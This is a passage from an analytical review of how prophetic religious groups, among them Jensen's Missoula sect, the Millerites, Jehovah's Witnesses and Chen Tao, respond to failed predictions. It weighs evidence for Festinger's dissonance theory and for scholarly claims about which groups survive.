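Martin's group and the True Word sect proclaimed victory when their prophecies failed, while the believers in Missoula were demoralized. Balch and colleagues traced the difference to what happened in the hours just after the failure. Martin had an explanation before dawn, while most of her followers were with her. The True Word sect's shelters each had a strong leader and were connected by intercom, so the leaders could answer doubts as soon as they arose.

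In both groups, members then faced reporters together. Balch's team argued that believers facing skeptics tend to act as believers whatever they privately feel, and that this renews their commitment. Jensen's followers had no such occasion, because they were in separate shelters or at home, with CB radios but no plan for staying in touch. He kept revising his explanations for months, and they reached his followers haphazardly by word of mouth.

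The researchers drew three tentative hypotheses from the comparison. Members would become badly demoralized if their leader was slow to explain the failure and restore order. Believers who had to explain the failure in public would profess stronger convictions and try harder to persuade others. People would also feel a greater need to convince others if the prediction was central to their identity as believers.

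Three groups are too few to test three hypotheses, and in one of the groups, Martin's, a researcher had intervened just before she produced her explanation. Another weakness of the hypothesis about identity is that Balch's team assumed the flood prediction was all that made someone a member of Martin's group, whereas Melton points to the elaborate occult cosmology behind the prediction.

Palmer and Finn (1992), in *Coping with Apocalypse in Canada*, compared two groups in Quebec: La Mission de l'Esprit Saint and the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, led by Winifred Barton. La Mission grew out of Catholic fervor and millennial hope (CDAMM, *La Mission de l’Esprit-Saint*). In 1973 its leader in Montreal told the congregation that his dead father had warned him in a dream about the end of the world. He advised them to store food, diapers and clothing, and to stay away from their meeting hall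 until they heard more. A core group of members began building an underground bunker for the end, which they expected in 1975.

Palmer and Finn asked why one group failed after its disappointment while the other thrived. They suggested that waiting for the end is more like an initiation ritual into a new type of religious organization than like a set of beliefs. On this view, how a group fares depends heavily on how good the ritual is. Barton gave her followers an "aesthetically satisfying apocalypse", whereas the Mission's was a fiasco. Palmer and Finn argued that a prophet who is a skillful "stage manager" can spare followers cognitive dissonance and leave them in what they called "noncognitive consonance", which seems to mean a feeling that things fit together whether or not the prediction came true.

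The idea also fits the silent dinner in Missoula. Jensen had assumed that people would spend about two weeks underground, and he had prepared nothing for an evening on which no bombs fell. But a ritual is difficult to judge apart from its results, because anyone who knows that a group fell apart will be tempted to call its last gathering a fiasco. A better test would be to have people rate descriptions of such gatherings without knowing what happened to the groups. The Institute's success did not last either. Kelly notes that it was already defunct when a later reviewer listed it as a survivor.

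### From accounts to disclaimers

Jensen and Chase eventually had plenty of explanations. Balch and colleagues sorted them into seven kinds of account.

| Account | Example |
|---|---|
| The prophecy came true spiritually | In 1986 Halley's comet missed the earth, but Jensen's message hit it as a "spiritual stone" |
| It came true physically, in an unexpected way | Calls from reporters as far away as Australia fulfilled a verse about an angel pouring a bowl of wrath into the air |
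| The leaders miscalculated the date | Chase added a biblical "season" of three months to a failed date in November 1992 and arrived at the World Trade Center bombing of February 1993 |
| It was a prediction, not a prophecy | Prophecies come from God, but Chase only interpreted the Bible and could make mistakes |
| The leaders had a duty to warn people | If New York had burned while they kept silent, they would have had blood on their hands |
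| God granted a reprieve | The sect needed more time to recruit the 144,000 |
| It was a test of faith | Noah also predicted the flood several times before it came |

Some of these accounts contradict each other, because the original date can't have been both correct but postponed by God and a miscalculation by Jensen. The two leaders used both explanations, and in October 1994 Chase claimed "a 100 percent track record". Ordinary members were more selective about what they accepted. In 1980 they quickly adopted the comparison with Noah, but most were skeptical when Jensen announced that the Soviet Union had launched a nuclear-armed satellite at exactly the predicted moment.

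Members reused their accounts (explanations given after a prophecy failed) as disclaimers (hedges given before a prediction fell due). After the 1980 prophecy failed, they said it had been a test. By 1986 they were saying in advance that the next one might be a test too.

Jensen predicted that Halley's comet would enter orbit around the earth on 29 April 1986 and break up, and that the rest would crash a year later. Members talked about the comet at nearly every meeting, and in March the group issued a press release. But they made hardly any preparations. Jensen said the mountains would protect Missoula and members could stockpile everything they needed in three days. Meanwhile, the group's comet expert suggested that God might be using the comet to distract people from asteroids, and others pointed out that Jensen was "only a man".

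On the eve of the date, the group held a potluck dinner, as it had in 1980. Jensen did not address the group, and nobody mentioned the comet. The next morning people went to work or school as usual. Members again did no extra proselytizing, but this time Mahnke saw no confusion or disillusionment. Former members said almost everyone ignored the 1987 date.

Chase's predictions in the 1990s were smaller. Most were that terrorists would plant a nuclear bomb in New York. This was to be one step in a longer process, so the failure of any single date mattered less. Twice members boxed up their possessions and camped in parks or backyards to wait for an earthquake. Some newer members stored survival gear, but those who had been through the failures of the 1980s were the least likely to take the dates seriously. A former official of the sect thought most members would be "really shocked" if a prediction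 came true. By 1996 the researchers found only one member who still placed much emphasis on the dates, and he said he would leave if there was no nuclear war by 2000.

From 1993 the leaders hedged too. One of the dates predicted for the bombing of New York was 4 September 1993, the third anniversary of the death of Jensen's wife, Opal. Before that day was over, Jensen suggested that the real date might be the anniversary of her burial, four days later. Before the next date, Chase said he didn't really care whether the bombing came "today, tomorrow, or next year".

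Balch and colleagues call this a culture of dissonance reduction. They argue that members learned to prevent the discomfort of a failure, so later failures no longer met the conditions of Festinger's theory. A simpler explanation is that people who have watched a forecaster miss several times expect him to miss again. One member gave roughly this reason for not worrying. The researchers did not measure discomfort, so they cannot show that the disclaimers were meant to reduce it.

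The disclaimers that Jensen was only human, or that God might be testing them, let members discount his dates and keep their faith in his mission. If they had merely lowered their expectations because they thought he was unreliable, they might also have stopped believing that he was the Promised One.

### Committees take over

As members lost interest in the dates, the sect gave them other things to do. In 1991 Jensen set up a council of twelve people to prepare for a world government after the apocalypse. Its meetings grew longer and more frequent, and its members argued about administrative detail, plans for that government, and other believers' marriages and gambling. The council passed laws for the sect and followed Robert's Rules of Order, a manual of parliamentary procedure. In Missoula the sect had both a city council and a county council, although it probably had fewer than a hundred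 members in all. Believers also sang in a choir, appeared on a public-access television show and demonstrated against the American government's treatment of Iraq.

Balch and colleagues call this goal displacement, in which an organization replaces its original goals with more achievable ones and the means of reaching a goal become ends in themselves. Members prepared for a holocaust in 1980, but by the 1990s they were building the administration that was supposed to follow it.

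The failed prophecies may not have caused the change. The researchers found no evidence that Chase's repeated failed predictions in the 1990s had prompted it. Former council members offered two explanations. One was that Opal Jensen's death in 1990 had made her husband think about who would carry on his mission. The other was that the new offices and activities kept members motivated as the predictions became less compelling. Only the second explanation links the committees to the prophecies, and it does so indirectly.

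If the council was meant to hold the sect together, it partly backfired. Defections accelerated in the 1990s, and Balch and colleagues attribute them to doctrinal disputes and to members' resentment of the council for intruding on their private lives.

### Leaders and ordinary members

Jensen and Chase reacted to failure much more as Festinger, Riecken and Schachter would have expected. After each missed date they quickly issued press releases insisting that they had been right, and sent them even to the Vatican and the United Nations. They gave interviews eagerly and urged their followers to recruit. After two failed dates for the destruction of New York, Chase said they had made no mistake, "not even a teeny eeny one". Most ordinary members did none of this. Balch and colleagues concluded that the theory does not distinguish between people who make prophecies and people who follow them.

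This makes a leader's statements poor evidence of what a group believes. In the 1990s, one of Jensen's staunchest supporters was telling prospective members not to rely on Chase's predictions, and said that people would rather Chase stopped making them. A journalist who read only the press releases from those years would have pictured an intensely excited sect.

But the leaders fit the theory less well than the 1997 chapter suggests. They issued strident press releases before and after every date, which shows more clearly that they kept seeking publicity than that they sought more of it. In 1983 Balch and colleagues had also described Jensen's efforts in the summer of 1980 as subdued. He issued one press release, wrote a long letter that the local paper did not print and answered the reporters who called him, but did nothing else to spread his message. This is hard to reconcile with the later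 statement that he and Chase never seemed disheartened.

Dissonance theory can explain part of the gap between leaders and members, because Jensen had staked his authority on the date in print. But his followers had also committed themselves heavily in 1980, with debts and long-distance moves, and they still would not take his books. Jensen, a chiropractor with a criminal conviction, also depended on his followers for his position, so he had good reason to sound confident in public whatever he thought in private.

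### What the observers could not see

The researchers could not tell what people privately believed just by being present. Most believers seemed unconcerned on the night of 29 April, and some took months to admit how badly the failure had shaken them. The researchers learned this from later conversations, although they had criticized Hardyck and Braden for relying on interviews after the event. They also could not be sure whether members who claimed to have doubted all along had hidden their doubts before the date or invented them afterward.

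The studies also don't show how much individuals changed their minds over the fifteen years. The veterans who shrugged off Chase's predictions may have learned from experience, or the people who cared most about dates may have left, leaving those who had never cared as much.

It is equally hard to say why people left. Defectors usually blamed quarrels or disputes over doctrine, but the researchers acknowledged that the failed prophecy might have contributed to their disillusionment. The researchers had no similar sect without a predicted date for comparison. They may also have influenced events, since they helped stock the shelters and assemble Jensen's book, and their interest may have encouraged some believers or made others guarded. After the failure, members avoided eye contact with Balch, gave him brief answers and acted as if he were not there.

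Balch's team avoided the common problem of survivorship bias in their first study by choosing the sect before its date had passed. But the later studies do have this bias, because researchers can observe how people respond to a twentieth failed prophecy only in a group that outlasted the first nineteen, and the Arkansas believers had left after the first.

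## Historical records of schism and survival over decades

Balch and his colleagues followed one small sect for fifteen years. The Millerites expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and historians can trace what happened to them over more than a century and a half through newspapers, letters and church membership figures. Historians can see which groups lasted and which only looked strong at first. They know much less about individuals, because nobody questioned ordinary Millerites before the date, and most memoirs come from people who kept part of the faith.

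William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in upstate New York, calculated that Christ would return in 1843. Ryrie (2017) explains in *America's Advents* that Miller relied on a passage in the Book of Daniel in which the sanctuary is to be cleansed after 2,300 days. He read the days as years and the cleansing as Christ's return, and counted from 457 BCE. Pressed to be more exact, he settled on the twelve months ending 21 March 1844.

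When those months had passed, a little-known preacher named Samuel Snow announced a corrected date, 22 October, and the excitement rose higher than before. Miller and his publicist, Joshua Himes, were wary of the new date. They accepted it late, and largely because they admired the effect of Snow's message on believers. On 16 October Himes's newspaper carried an announcement that no issue was being prepared for the following week.

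This is the closest the Millerites came to the reaction that Festinger, Riecken and Schachter described, since a failure in March led to fiercer preaching by the autumn. But several quiet months passed first, and nobody was trying to win converts to the old date. The new energy came with a new prediction by a different man.

### How many gave up

*A Feast of Reason* (Crocombe, 2011), a doctoral thesis on Miller's reading of the Bible, collects reports of the days after 22 October. One believer, Henry Emmons, waited until noon on the 23rd, then grew faint and lay in bed for two days "sick with disappointment". Children in the street asked Millerites whether they had a ticket to go up. A mob attacked one congregation with clubs and knives, and people in Toronto tarred and feathered another group.

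Crocombe thinks most Millerites probably gave up their beliefs and tried to rebuild their lives, but Melton maintains that most were not ready to give up. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody knows how many Millerites there were. Miller had wanted people to stay in their own churches, and no central roll of his followers existed. Melton uses an estimate of 50,000, while Crocombe gives a range of 50,000 to 200,000. EGW Writings, an online library of Seventh-day Adventist literature, puts the main body of those who still awaited Christ, but no longer thought 1844 had fulfilled a prophecy, at about 30,000. That is 60 percent of the lowest estimate and 15 percent of the highest, so either Melton or Crocombe could be right.

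### Three explanations of one day

Miller complained that in a single week he received sixteen papers that all claimed to be Adventist but advocated different views. Crocombe holds Miller partly responsible, because his published rules for reading the Bible encouraged every believer to work out doctrine alone. Some people set new dates in 1845. Others decided that the world had entered a thousand-year Sabbath and stopped working. In one such group, according to Ryrie, the men rebuked the women for breaking the Sabbath, but changed their minds when their meals stopped. Snow eventually proclaimed himself the prophet Elijah.

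Most believers who kept their hope settled on one of three explanations. Himes came to believe that the calculation was wrong and that nothing had happened on 22 October. He still expected Christ to come soon and thought believers should keep preaching.

In January 1845 Apollos Hale and Joseph Turner argued that the date was right and that Christ had come spiritually, as the bridegroom in the parable of the ten virgins. In the parable the door closes once the wedding party has gone in, so they concluded that nobody else could now be saved. People called this belief the "shut door".

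Hiram Edson, an Adventist in Port Gibson, New York, also kept the date but changed the event. He and two friends, O. R. L. Crosier and F. B. Hahn, decided that the sanctuary in Daniel was in heaven, and that on 22 October Christ had entered its inner room, where he had work to do before he returned to earth.

These explanations mainly affected proselytizing, since there was no point in seeking converts if the door was shut. According to EGW Writings' *The Prophetic Faith of Our Fathers, vol. 4*, Turner reported that in every place he visited he found many believers, probably a majority, who thought their work for the world was done. Even Miller wrote that November, in a letter reproduced by EGW Writings, that God "has shut the door". Contrary to what Festinger and his coauthors would have expected, the people who defended the date most firmly had a doctrinal reason not to recruit, while those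 who went back to preaching were mainly those who admitted a mistake.

In Melton's version, Edson's explanation came to him on the morning of 23 October, while he was on his way to comfort other believers. But the only first-hand account is an undated manuscript that Edson apparently wrote many years later, and Crocombe warns that later authors' ideas probably influenced it. Josiah Litch, a Millerite leader, had already made part of the argument in March 1844, after the spring date failed, when he wrote that nobody had proved that the cleansing of the sanctuary was the coming of Christ. Litch never built a group on this idea, and he sided with Himes.

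### The Albany Conference

In March 1845 Himes called a conference in Albany, New York, and invited only those who still held "the original faith". It opened on 29 April. Miller attended, but several other leaders, including Turner and Snow, did not. The delegates agreed on ten points of belief and a plan for evangelism that included Sunday schools and ordained ministers. They also passed resolutions against practices they found extreme, such as shaving one's head and behaving like a child.

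Two other decisions mattered more in the long run. The delegates declared that they had no confidence in new visions or revelations, and they refused fellowship with anyone who taught "Jewish fables", meaning a Saturday Sabbath. They also gave up the idea that 1844 had fulfilled any prophecy. According to EGW Writings, this cut off the fanatics Himes feared, but also sober Adventists who believed that God had led them to the date.

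Before the Albany conference, a believer could hold almost any view of October 1844 and remain an Adventist in good standing. Afterward, those who still held to the date, observed Saturday or trusted visions had to meet somewhere else. EGW Writings' *Three Post-1844 Divisions* reports that many who thought Christ had already come in spirit joined the Shakers in 1846. The Shakers were a celibate sect who taught that Christ's return was gradual and could already be seen in their own communities. Enoch Jacobs, an Adventist editor who had urged others to join them, eventually left. According to Ryrie, he reportedly preferred hell with his wife to a celibate life apart from her.

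### Fifty people in 1846

One small faction accepted everything that the Albany conference had rejected. Its members kept Edson's explanation, observed the Sabbath on Saturday, and believed in the visions of Ellen Harmon, a Millerite from Maine who later married the preacher James White. She had her first vision in December 1844, when she was seventeen. In it, Adventists walked a high path lit from behind by the message of 1844, and those who denied the light fell off. By 1846 the faction had about fifty members.

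They disagreed among themselves at first. The Whites held a series of meetings in 1848, and Ellen White wrote that hardly two of the thirty-five people at the one in Volney, New York, agreed. Each wanted to preach to the visitors. She and her husband replied that they had come to teach, not to listen. Crocombe lists five doctrines that the group came to share around this time: Christ's visible return, his work in the heavenly sanctuary, the Saturday Sabbath, Ellen White's gift of prophecy, and the belief that the dead are unconscious until the resurrection. Of these, only the sanctuary doctrine explains what happened in 1844.

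These believers also accepted the shut door for several years, which limited their preaching to other Adventists. By 1851 outsiders were asking to join and members were having children, and the Whites quietly dropped the doctrine. They also refused to set any more dates, and taught that Christ was now reviewing the record of human sins, a task with no stated end. The group took the name Seventh-day Adventists in 1860. Ryrie gives its size as about 200 in 1850, 3,500 in 1860 and 75,000 by 1900.

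Catholic Encyclopedia's *Adventists* listed six bodies descended from Miller's movement in 1907.

| Body | Distinctive belief | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh-day Adventists | Saturday Sabbath; Ellen White as a prophet | 76,102 |
| Advent Christians | The dead are unconscious; the wicked will be destroyed | 26,500 |
| Life and Advent Union | The wicked will never rise | 3,800 |
| Age-to-Come Adventists | Eternal life comes only through Christ; the wicked will be destroyed | 1,872 |
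| Evangelical Adventists | The dead are conscious; the wicked will go to hell forever | 1,147 |
| Church of God | Like the Seventh-day Adventists, but without Ellen White's prophecies | 647 |

The Evangelical Adventists, whom the encyclopedia called the original stock, were the direct heirs of Miller and Himes. Sixty years after the 1845 meeting at Albany, they made up about 1 percent of all Adventists, while Ellen Harmon's followers made up more than two-thirds. An observer at Albany would have expected the Evangelical Adventists to be the group that survived, and might never have heard of Harmon.

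These numbers also bear on a dispute about *When Prophecy Fails*, which states that the Millerite movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845. Melton replied that there are several million Millerites today. He is right that the book was wrong, since tens of thousands of people still expected Christ in 1845. But present-day membership is weak evidence of how believers react to a failed prophecy. A group of 200 cannot reach 3,500 in ten years by having children, so nearly all of its new members were converts, many of whom had never expected Christ to return on 22 October. *Apocalypticism in Seventh-day Adventism* (Encyclopedia of Millennialism, 2000) reports that recent growth has been concentrated in the developing world. Melton also states that most Millerites gradually embraced Edson's solution, which doesn't fit the figures unless most Millerites had died or left Adventism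 before it was presented to them.

### The early dates of the Jehovah's Witnesses

The Jehovah's Witnesses also descend from Miller's movement, though less directly. Their founder, Charles Taze Russell, was born in 1852 and as a teenager joined the mainstream Adventists who followed Miller and Himes. Russell calculated that Christ had begun an invisible presence on earth in 1874, a year that had recently passed without incident, and that this period would end in 1914. Watchtower's *Testing and Sifting From Within*, part of the Witnesses' own history, reports that over nearly four decades they distributed millions of publications about the year 1914.

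Some early members expected to be taken up to heaven in 1914, though Russell had begun to hedge as the year approached. He died in 1916, and Joseph Franklin Rutherford won control of the organization after a struggle. Rutherford taught that the World War showed the end had begun in 1914. He then announced that the Old Testament patriarchs would rise from the dead in 1925. They did not, and Watchtower acknowledges that attendance at meetings fell. Ryrie calls this the movement's lowest point.

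The sociologist Joseph Zygmunt studied the Witnesses in *Prophetic Failure and Chiliastic Identity* (1970). Two years later he proposed three ways that groups adapt to a failed prophecy, which Melton summarizes. A group may admit an error of dating and set a new or vaguer time, blame some force that interfered with the timetable, or claim that the prophecy came true at least in part. The Witnesses claimed partial fulfillment for 1914, and the war made that claim easier to believe. No similar event supported their prophecy for 1925. For much of the twentieth century they relied on a vaguer time, teaching that the new world would come before the generation that saw 1914 had passed away. In 1995 they changed their definition of "generation".

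The article *1925* on JWfacts, a website critical of the Witnesses, quotes a 2025 issue of their magazine, *The Watchtower*, as saying that "many Bible Students expected" paradise on earth in 1925. The quoted wording omits that their president had told them to expect it.

### Did the failures change the dates?

Chryssides (2010), in *‘They keep changing the dates’*, rejects the usual picture of the Witnesses as people who predict, fail and predict again. Many of their dates, such as 1799 and 1846, referred to events that had already happened when Russell wrote about them. Others marked different steps in a long timetable, including events in heaven, rather than repeated attempts to date the same event. Chryssides argues that when dates did change, it was mainly because of a new reading of biblical chronology.

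His best example is 1975. Russell dated the creation of Adam to 4129 BCE, so 6,000 years of human history ended in about 1873. Two Bible verses disagree by a century about how long judges ruled Israel, and Russell resolved this by assuming that a copyist had mistaken one Hebrew letter for another. In 1935 a Witness magazine rejected that assumption, and the organization later removed a hundred years from its chronology. That change and some smaller corrections moved Adam's creation to 4026 BCE and the end of the 6,000 years to 1975. On this account, 1975 replaced 1873 because the arithmetic had changed, not because anyone was disappointed about 1873.

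This explains well where the number 1975 came from, but not as well why some dates survived every revision. Russell had reached 1914 by counting 2,520 years from a Babylonian conquest of Jerusalem that he put in 606 BCE. But there was no year zero, so 2,520 years from 606 BCE end in 1915. The organization later moved the conquest to 607 BCE, which makes the count end in 1914. Chryssides treats this as a minor adjustment, but it looks more like the organization changed the chronology because 1914 was too important to give up.

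Chryssides concedes that expectations for 1914, 1925 and 1975 failed, and in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, the journal version of his argument, he claims only that revised chronology accounts for more of the changes than failure does. He also holds that Witness publications said little about 1975 and that convention speakers did most to raise hopes. Watchtower Documents' *1975 New Info*, from a critics' archive, traces the expectation to a book the Witnesses released in 1966, which included a table ending 6,000 years of human history in 1975, and to later articles in their publications. The Witnesses acknowledge in their own history that they sometimes stated the idea as a possibility and "sometimes more firmly". Wherever the date came from, members who sold their houses to preach full-time before 1975 could be just as disappointed when it failed as they would have been if it had come from a vision.

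### Preaching before and after 1975

Unlike most religious groups, Jehovah's Witnesses recorded for decades how many hours their members spent preaching. In *It Separated the Wheat from the Chaff*, Singelenberg (1989) studied how the 1975 date affected the Dutch branch. Missionary zeal increased significantly before the date and declined by a similar amount afterward.

Worldwide totals show the same rise and fall. JWfacts' *Watchtower statistics from 1968* compiles them from the organization's yearly reports, and its count of baptisms for 1974 matches the figure Watchtower published at the time. The last column below divides total hours by the average number of active members (those who reported preaching).

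| Year | Average active members | Baptisms | Hours of preaching (millions) | Hours per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1,510,245 | 149,808 | 292.0 | 193 |
| 1972 | 1,596,442 | 163,123 | 291.9 | 183 |
| 1973 | 1,656,673 | 193,990 | 300.5 | 181 |
| 1974 | 1,880,713 | 297,872 | 371.1 | 197 |
| 1975 | 2,062,449 | 295,073 | 382.3 | 185 |
| 1976 | 2,138,537 | 182,587 | 341.6 | 160 |
| 1977 | 2,117,194 | 114,786 | 302.0 | 143 |
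| 1978 | 2,086,698 | 88,361 | 290.2 | 139 |
| 1979 | 2,097,070 | 106,102 | 299.8 | 143 |

Total preaching hours rose by 27 percent from 1973 to 1975, but the number of active members rose by almost as much, so the average member preached only slightly more. From 1975 to 1978 total hours fell by 24 percent, even though there were slightly more active members in 1978 than in 1975, because the average member preached a quarter less. Membership dipped only slightly in 1977 and 1978, so someone who looked at membership alone might have concluded that the failure hardly mattered.

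The dip reflects a fall in recruitment rather than a mass departure. The Witnesses baptized about 203,000 people in 1977 and 1978, yet active membership ended about 52,000 lower than in 1976. If baptisms roughly measure the number of newcomers, about 255,000 people died or stopped preaching in those two years, or 12 percent of the 1976 membership. The same calculation gives 14 percent for 1972 and 1973, before the excitement peaked, so the rate of loss had not risen. But baptisms were 70 percent lower in 1978 than in 1975, so far fewer people came in to replace those who were lost.

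The calculation is rough, because many people start preaching before they are baptized, and worldwide totals could hide heavy losses in particular countries. Members also reported their own hours. Still, this is the largest collection of figures on proselytizing around a failed date, and it shows a sustained fall where Festinger and his coauthors would have predicted a rise. By 2017, according to Ryrie, the Witnesses had about eight million active members, so the slump didn't last.

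### What a split requires

Neither the 1925 nor the 1975 failure produced a rival body on the scale of the Adventist churches, so disappointment alone is evidently not enough for a schism. The people who want to leave also need a different leader, an explanation that makes their side the true continuation of the group, and something to take with them, such as a newspaper, a building or a set of congregations.

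Among the Millerites, Himes, Turner, Hale and others had access to newspapers, local congregations answered to nobody, and any literate believer could use the movement's method. Kelly argues that groups whose prophecies rest on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, fare better after a failure than groups that depend on one person's revelations. Believers who can reinterpret a failed prophecy using their own Bibles have less reason to give it up, but the Millerite record suggests that they also have less reason to accept anyone else's reinterpretation.

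Russell, by contrast, set up a legal corporation in 1884 that owned the publications, so whoever controlled it controlled what members read. After Russell's death, Rutherford's opponents could leave, but they could not take the presses with them. In the years after 1925, Rutherford also took over the appointment of local elders, which left dissenters with even less to take.

When explanations for a failed prophecy compete, one that nobody can test has an advantage. In 1814 the English prophet Joanna Southcott announced, at 64, that she would give birth to a holy child called Shiloh, but she died without having a baby. Melton describes how a follower, George Turner, saved the prophecy by teaching that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven. Turner then predicted that the child would return in 1820. When that failed, he lost his standing to John Wroe, who taught that Shiloh would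 return after an indefinite period of testing. Ellen White's group made a similar choice when it stopped setting dates.

Many members of Chabad-Lubavitch, a Hasidic Jewish movement with its headquarters in Brooklyn, believed that their rebbe (spiritual leader), Menachem Mendel Schneerson, was the Messiah. He died in June 1994, leaving no successor. Some followers said that he would rise from the dead, a few denied that he had died, and others stopped claiming he was the Messiah or stopped discussing it in public. The factions have quarreled for years over the main synagogue, partly in court. But none of them has installed a new rebbe, and the worldwide network of emissaries has stayed together, so the movement has not split in the way the Millerites did. Unlike the Millerites, Lubavitchers had no dated prediction, only a widespread hope that Schneerson would reveal himself as the Messiah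 in his lifetime.

### Whether failure caused the splits

Several of the quarrels that divided the Adventists began before the prophecy failed. George Storrs published his attack on the immortality of the soul in 1841, before he became a Millerite, and by April 1844 Litch was publishing a periodical to oppose him. In the spring of 1844, a minister in New Hampshire began keeping the Saturday Sabbath after Rachel Oakes, a Seventh Day Baptist, challenged him. Charles Fitch, a Millerite preacher, was already calling on believers to leave the established churches in 1843, according to EGW Writings. Taylor's *Origins of Millerite Separatism* discusses historians who trace the break with those churches to conflicts over Millerite preaching that began in 1842.

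The predicted date held the movement together in the meantime. On 3 October 1844, nineteen days before the world was expected to end, the editor of a Millerite newspaper closed a discussion of the Sabbath by telling readers that he could not spare any more room for it. After 22 October, the editors had room for the arguments they had postponed, and the debates resumed.

The failure directly caused the division over whether 1844 had fulfilled a prophecy, because nobody could have had that argument beforehand. For the disputes over the Sabbath and the state of the dead, it only removed the reason to set them aside. Those disputes might have split the movement anyway, since American Protestants of the period often founded new denominations. The Church of God left the Seventh-day Adventists in 1864 and 1865 over Ellen White's authority, although no new date had failed.

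The link is weaker still for Chen Tao, a Taiwanese movement that mixed Buddhism, Taoism and flying saucers. Its leader, Hon-Ming Chen, moved his followers to Garland, Texas, because the name sounded to him like "God-land". He predicted that God would appear on television channel 18 across North America on 25 March 1998 and arrive in person six days later. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Chen Tao* reports that channel 18 showed static, that Chen advised reporters not to believe anything more he said, and that after the second prediction failed he offered to let anyone crucify or stone him within the next ten minutes.

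Most members left Garland that May as planned. About half returned to Taiwan because of visa problems, and the rest moved to upstate New York. Immigration law therefore partly explains why the group had shrunk to about thirty people by 1999. Chen had also predicted a flood in East Asia and a world war for 1999, and neither happened.

The schism came in 2002, when Chen fell out with senior members and they exiled him. Richard Liu, who had been his chief translator and then co-leader, took over and renamed the group the Grand True Way. It has since moved toward conventional Chinese Buddhism, which suggests that the remaining members no longer wanted prophecies. But the World Religions and Spirituality Project gives only "conflict" as the reason for the break, which came three years after the last failed predictions. The failures may have gradually weakened Chen's authority, or the senior members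 may have fallen out with him over something else. Chen had left an earlier flying-saucer group, taking a few members with him, because he thought its leaders were corrupt and its fees too high.

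## Reviews that count how many groups survive

Chen Tao outlived its failed predictions by years, while Martin's group scattered within weeks. Reviewers have collected published cases to find out which outcome is more typical. Many scholars of new religions came to believe that groups generally survive a failed prophecy, relying mainly on Melton's 1985 review and a 1999 review by the Canadian sociologist Lorne Dawson. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly reviewed the same literature and concluded that the most common outcome is that the group ends.

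### Melton's two responses

Melton argued that groups recover from a failed prophecy in two ways, one cultural and one social, and that the two work together.

In the cultural response, spiritualization, believers admit only a small and very human mistake and end up with a version of the prophecy that nobody can test.

Melton called the social response reaffirmation. Members turn inward and repair their ties to each other. They pray, sing familiar hymns, urge each other to stand firm and look to their leader for guidance. In his account of the Millerites, a group of Adventists waited in Hiram Edson's barn until midnight on 22 October 1844, and at dawn some went home. Edson led the rest in prayer. They talked through their confusion until they convinced each other that God would show them their error, then went out to comfort other Adventists rather than preach to the public.

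The True Word sect did something similar a few hours after leaving its fallout shelters. Mrs. Shepard asked the members, "Did you have victory?", and they answered together, "Yes, praise the Lord!" Later they reread the written record of her prophecies and decided that she had never predicted an imminent attack.

People reread prophecies in this way long before the modern sects. *The Truth of Messages from Beyond*, which compares UFO groups with the oracles in Herodotus, argues that outsiders confuse a prophetic sign with someone's interpretation of it. In the best-known example, the oracle at Delphi told King Croesus of Lydia that if he attacked Persia, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked, and his own empire was destroyed. A believer in the oracle could conclude that Croesus had misread a true message, just as Mrs. Shepard's followers decided that they had misread theirs.

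This supports Melton's claim that a group's members seldom see its prophecy as having failed, but it does not show how many members remain. On that question, Melton argued separately that if a prediction were all that held a group together, its failure should destroy the group. Most groups he knew of had not broken up when a date passed, so he inferred that belief and friendship must be holding them together. That inference depends on which groups people had been able to observe.

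Melton also wrote that testing tends to strengthen religious groups, but he had no measure of their strength before and after. His own distinction between committed believers and peripheral members suggests another explanation. In his description, peripheral members are still making friends in the group and may take the failure as proof that its beliefs are wrong. If they leave, the group's average commitment rises even if no one becomes more committed. This composition effect would feel like new strength to those who remain.

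### Dawson's conditions and Stone's objection

Dawson sorted the responses to failure into proselytizing, reaffirmation and various rationalizations, such as calling the failure a test of faith. He was more cautious than Melton about the 1954 case. Kelly reports that Dawson warned against relying on a single group in which so many adherents were covert researchers, and that he thought Festinger and his coauthors had overemphasized proselytizing. Dawson still concluded that they were right to predict that "many groups will survive the failure of prophecy".

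Counting surviving groups treats Festinger, Riecken and Schachter's theory as a prediction about organizations, but it was about what believers think and do. The members of a group can all keep their faith and still drift apart for practical reasons, such as having to pay rent. Kelly notes that many of Martin's followers had explored similar teachings before they met her, and that some stayed among New Age and UFO believers after leaving her.

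Dawson also looked for conditions that help a group to survive, and four of them recur in this literature:

- how far the group's teaching has prepared members for the event
- what members did to get ready for it, and how much
- how quickly and thoroughly the leaders respond to the failure
- how much support believers get from each other afterward

The history of Rouxism, another movement whose prophecy failed, suggests some odder conditions that help a group do better. One is soon redefining members' discomfort as pollution in an organ of the body and offering a ritual to cleanse it. Another is demoting unreliable members and raising the prophet's status.

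All of these conditions are plausible, but testing them requires comparing groups that survived with groups that dissolved. Suppose the leader explained the failure within a day in nine out of ten surviving groups, and also in nine out of ten groups that dissolved. Then the speed of the explanation made no difference. Balch and colleagues took a step in this direction by comparing three groups, one of which had responded badly, but three groups are too few to separate the effects of four conditions.

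Spiritualization raises a further difficulty because it takes time. A year later, the Universal Link's members were still working out what had happened at Christmas 1967. A group that falls apart in the first week has no time to develop a lasting reinterpretation, so groups that have one will tend to be older, whether or not it helped them. Attributing their survival to the reinterpretation would repeat an error that once made Academy Award winners appear to live almost four years longer than less successful actors. The original analysis counted the years winners had to live in order to win as part of their survival advantage. A corrected analysis put the advantage at about one year, which was not statistically significant.

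Jon Stone complains in *Prophecy and Dissonance* that scholars treat proselytizing, a different outcome from group survival, as both necessary and sufficient to confirm Festinger's theory. Melton had treated it in roughly this way when he recommended that scholars discard the theory because later researchers had not found the predicted increase in proselytizing. He also pointed out, four decades before Kelly's archival article, that Martin's group had sought press attention before the prophesied date as well as after it.

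Stone is right that believers can recruit for reasons unrelated to dissonance, such as a doctrine that requires 144,000 converts, and that they can reduce dissonance without recruiting anybody, by agreeing among themselves on an explanation. So a group's failure to recruit does not refute the whole theory. But Festinger and his coauthors predicted more proselytizing where their five conditions hold, and that was the most surprising part of the book. If researchers treat any response that might reduce discomfort as confirmation, it is hard to think of a response that would not qualify.

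### What each review counts as survival

Melton wrote that individuals and even thoughtful leaders may leave a group, "but the group survives". He did not say how many people have to remain, or for how long, for a group to count as surviving. His evidence varies widely from case to case.

| Group | What Melton offers as evidence that it lasted | Time since the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Joanna Southcott's followers | Most stayed after her death; two later bodies descend from them | About 170 years |
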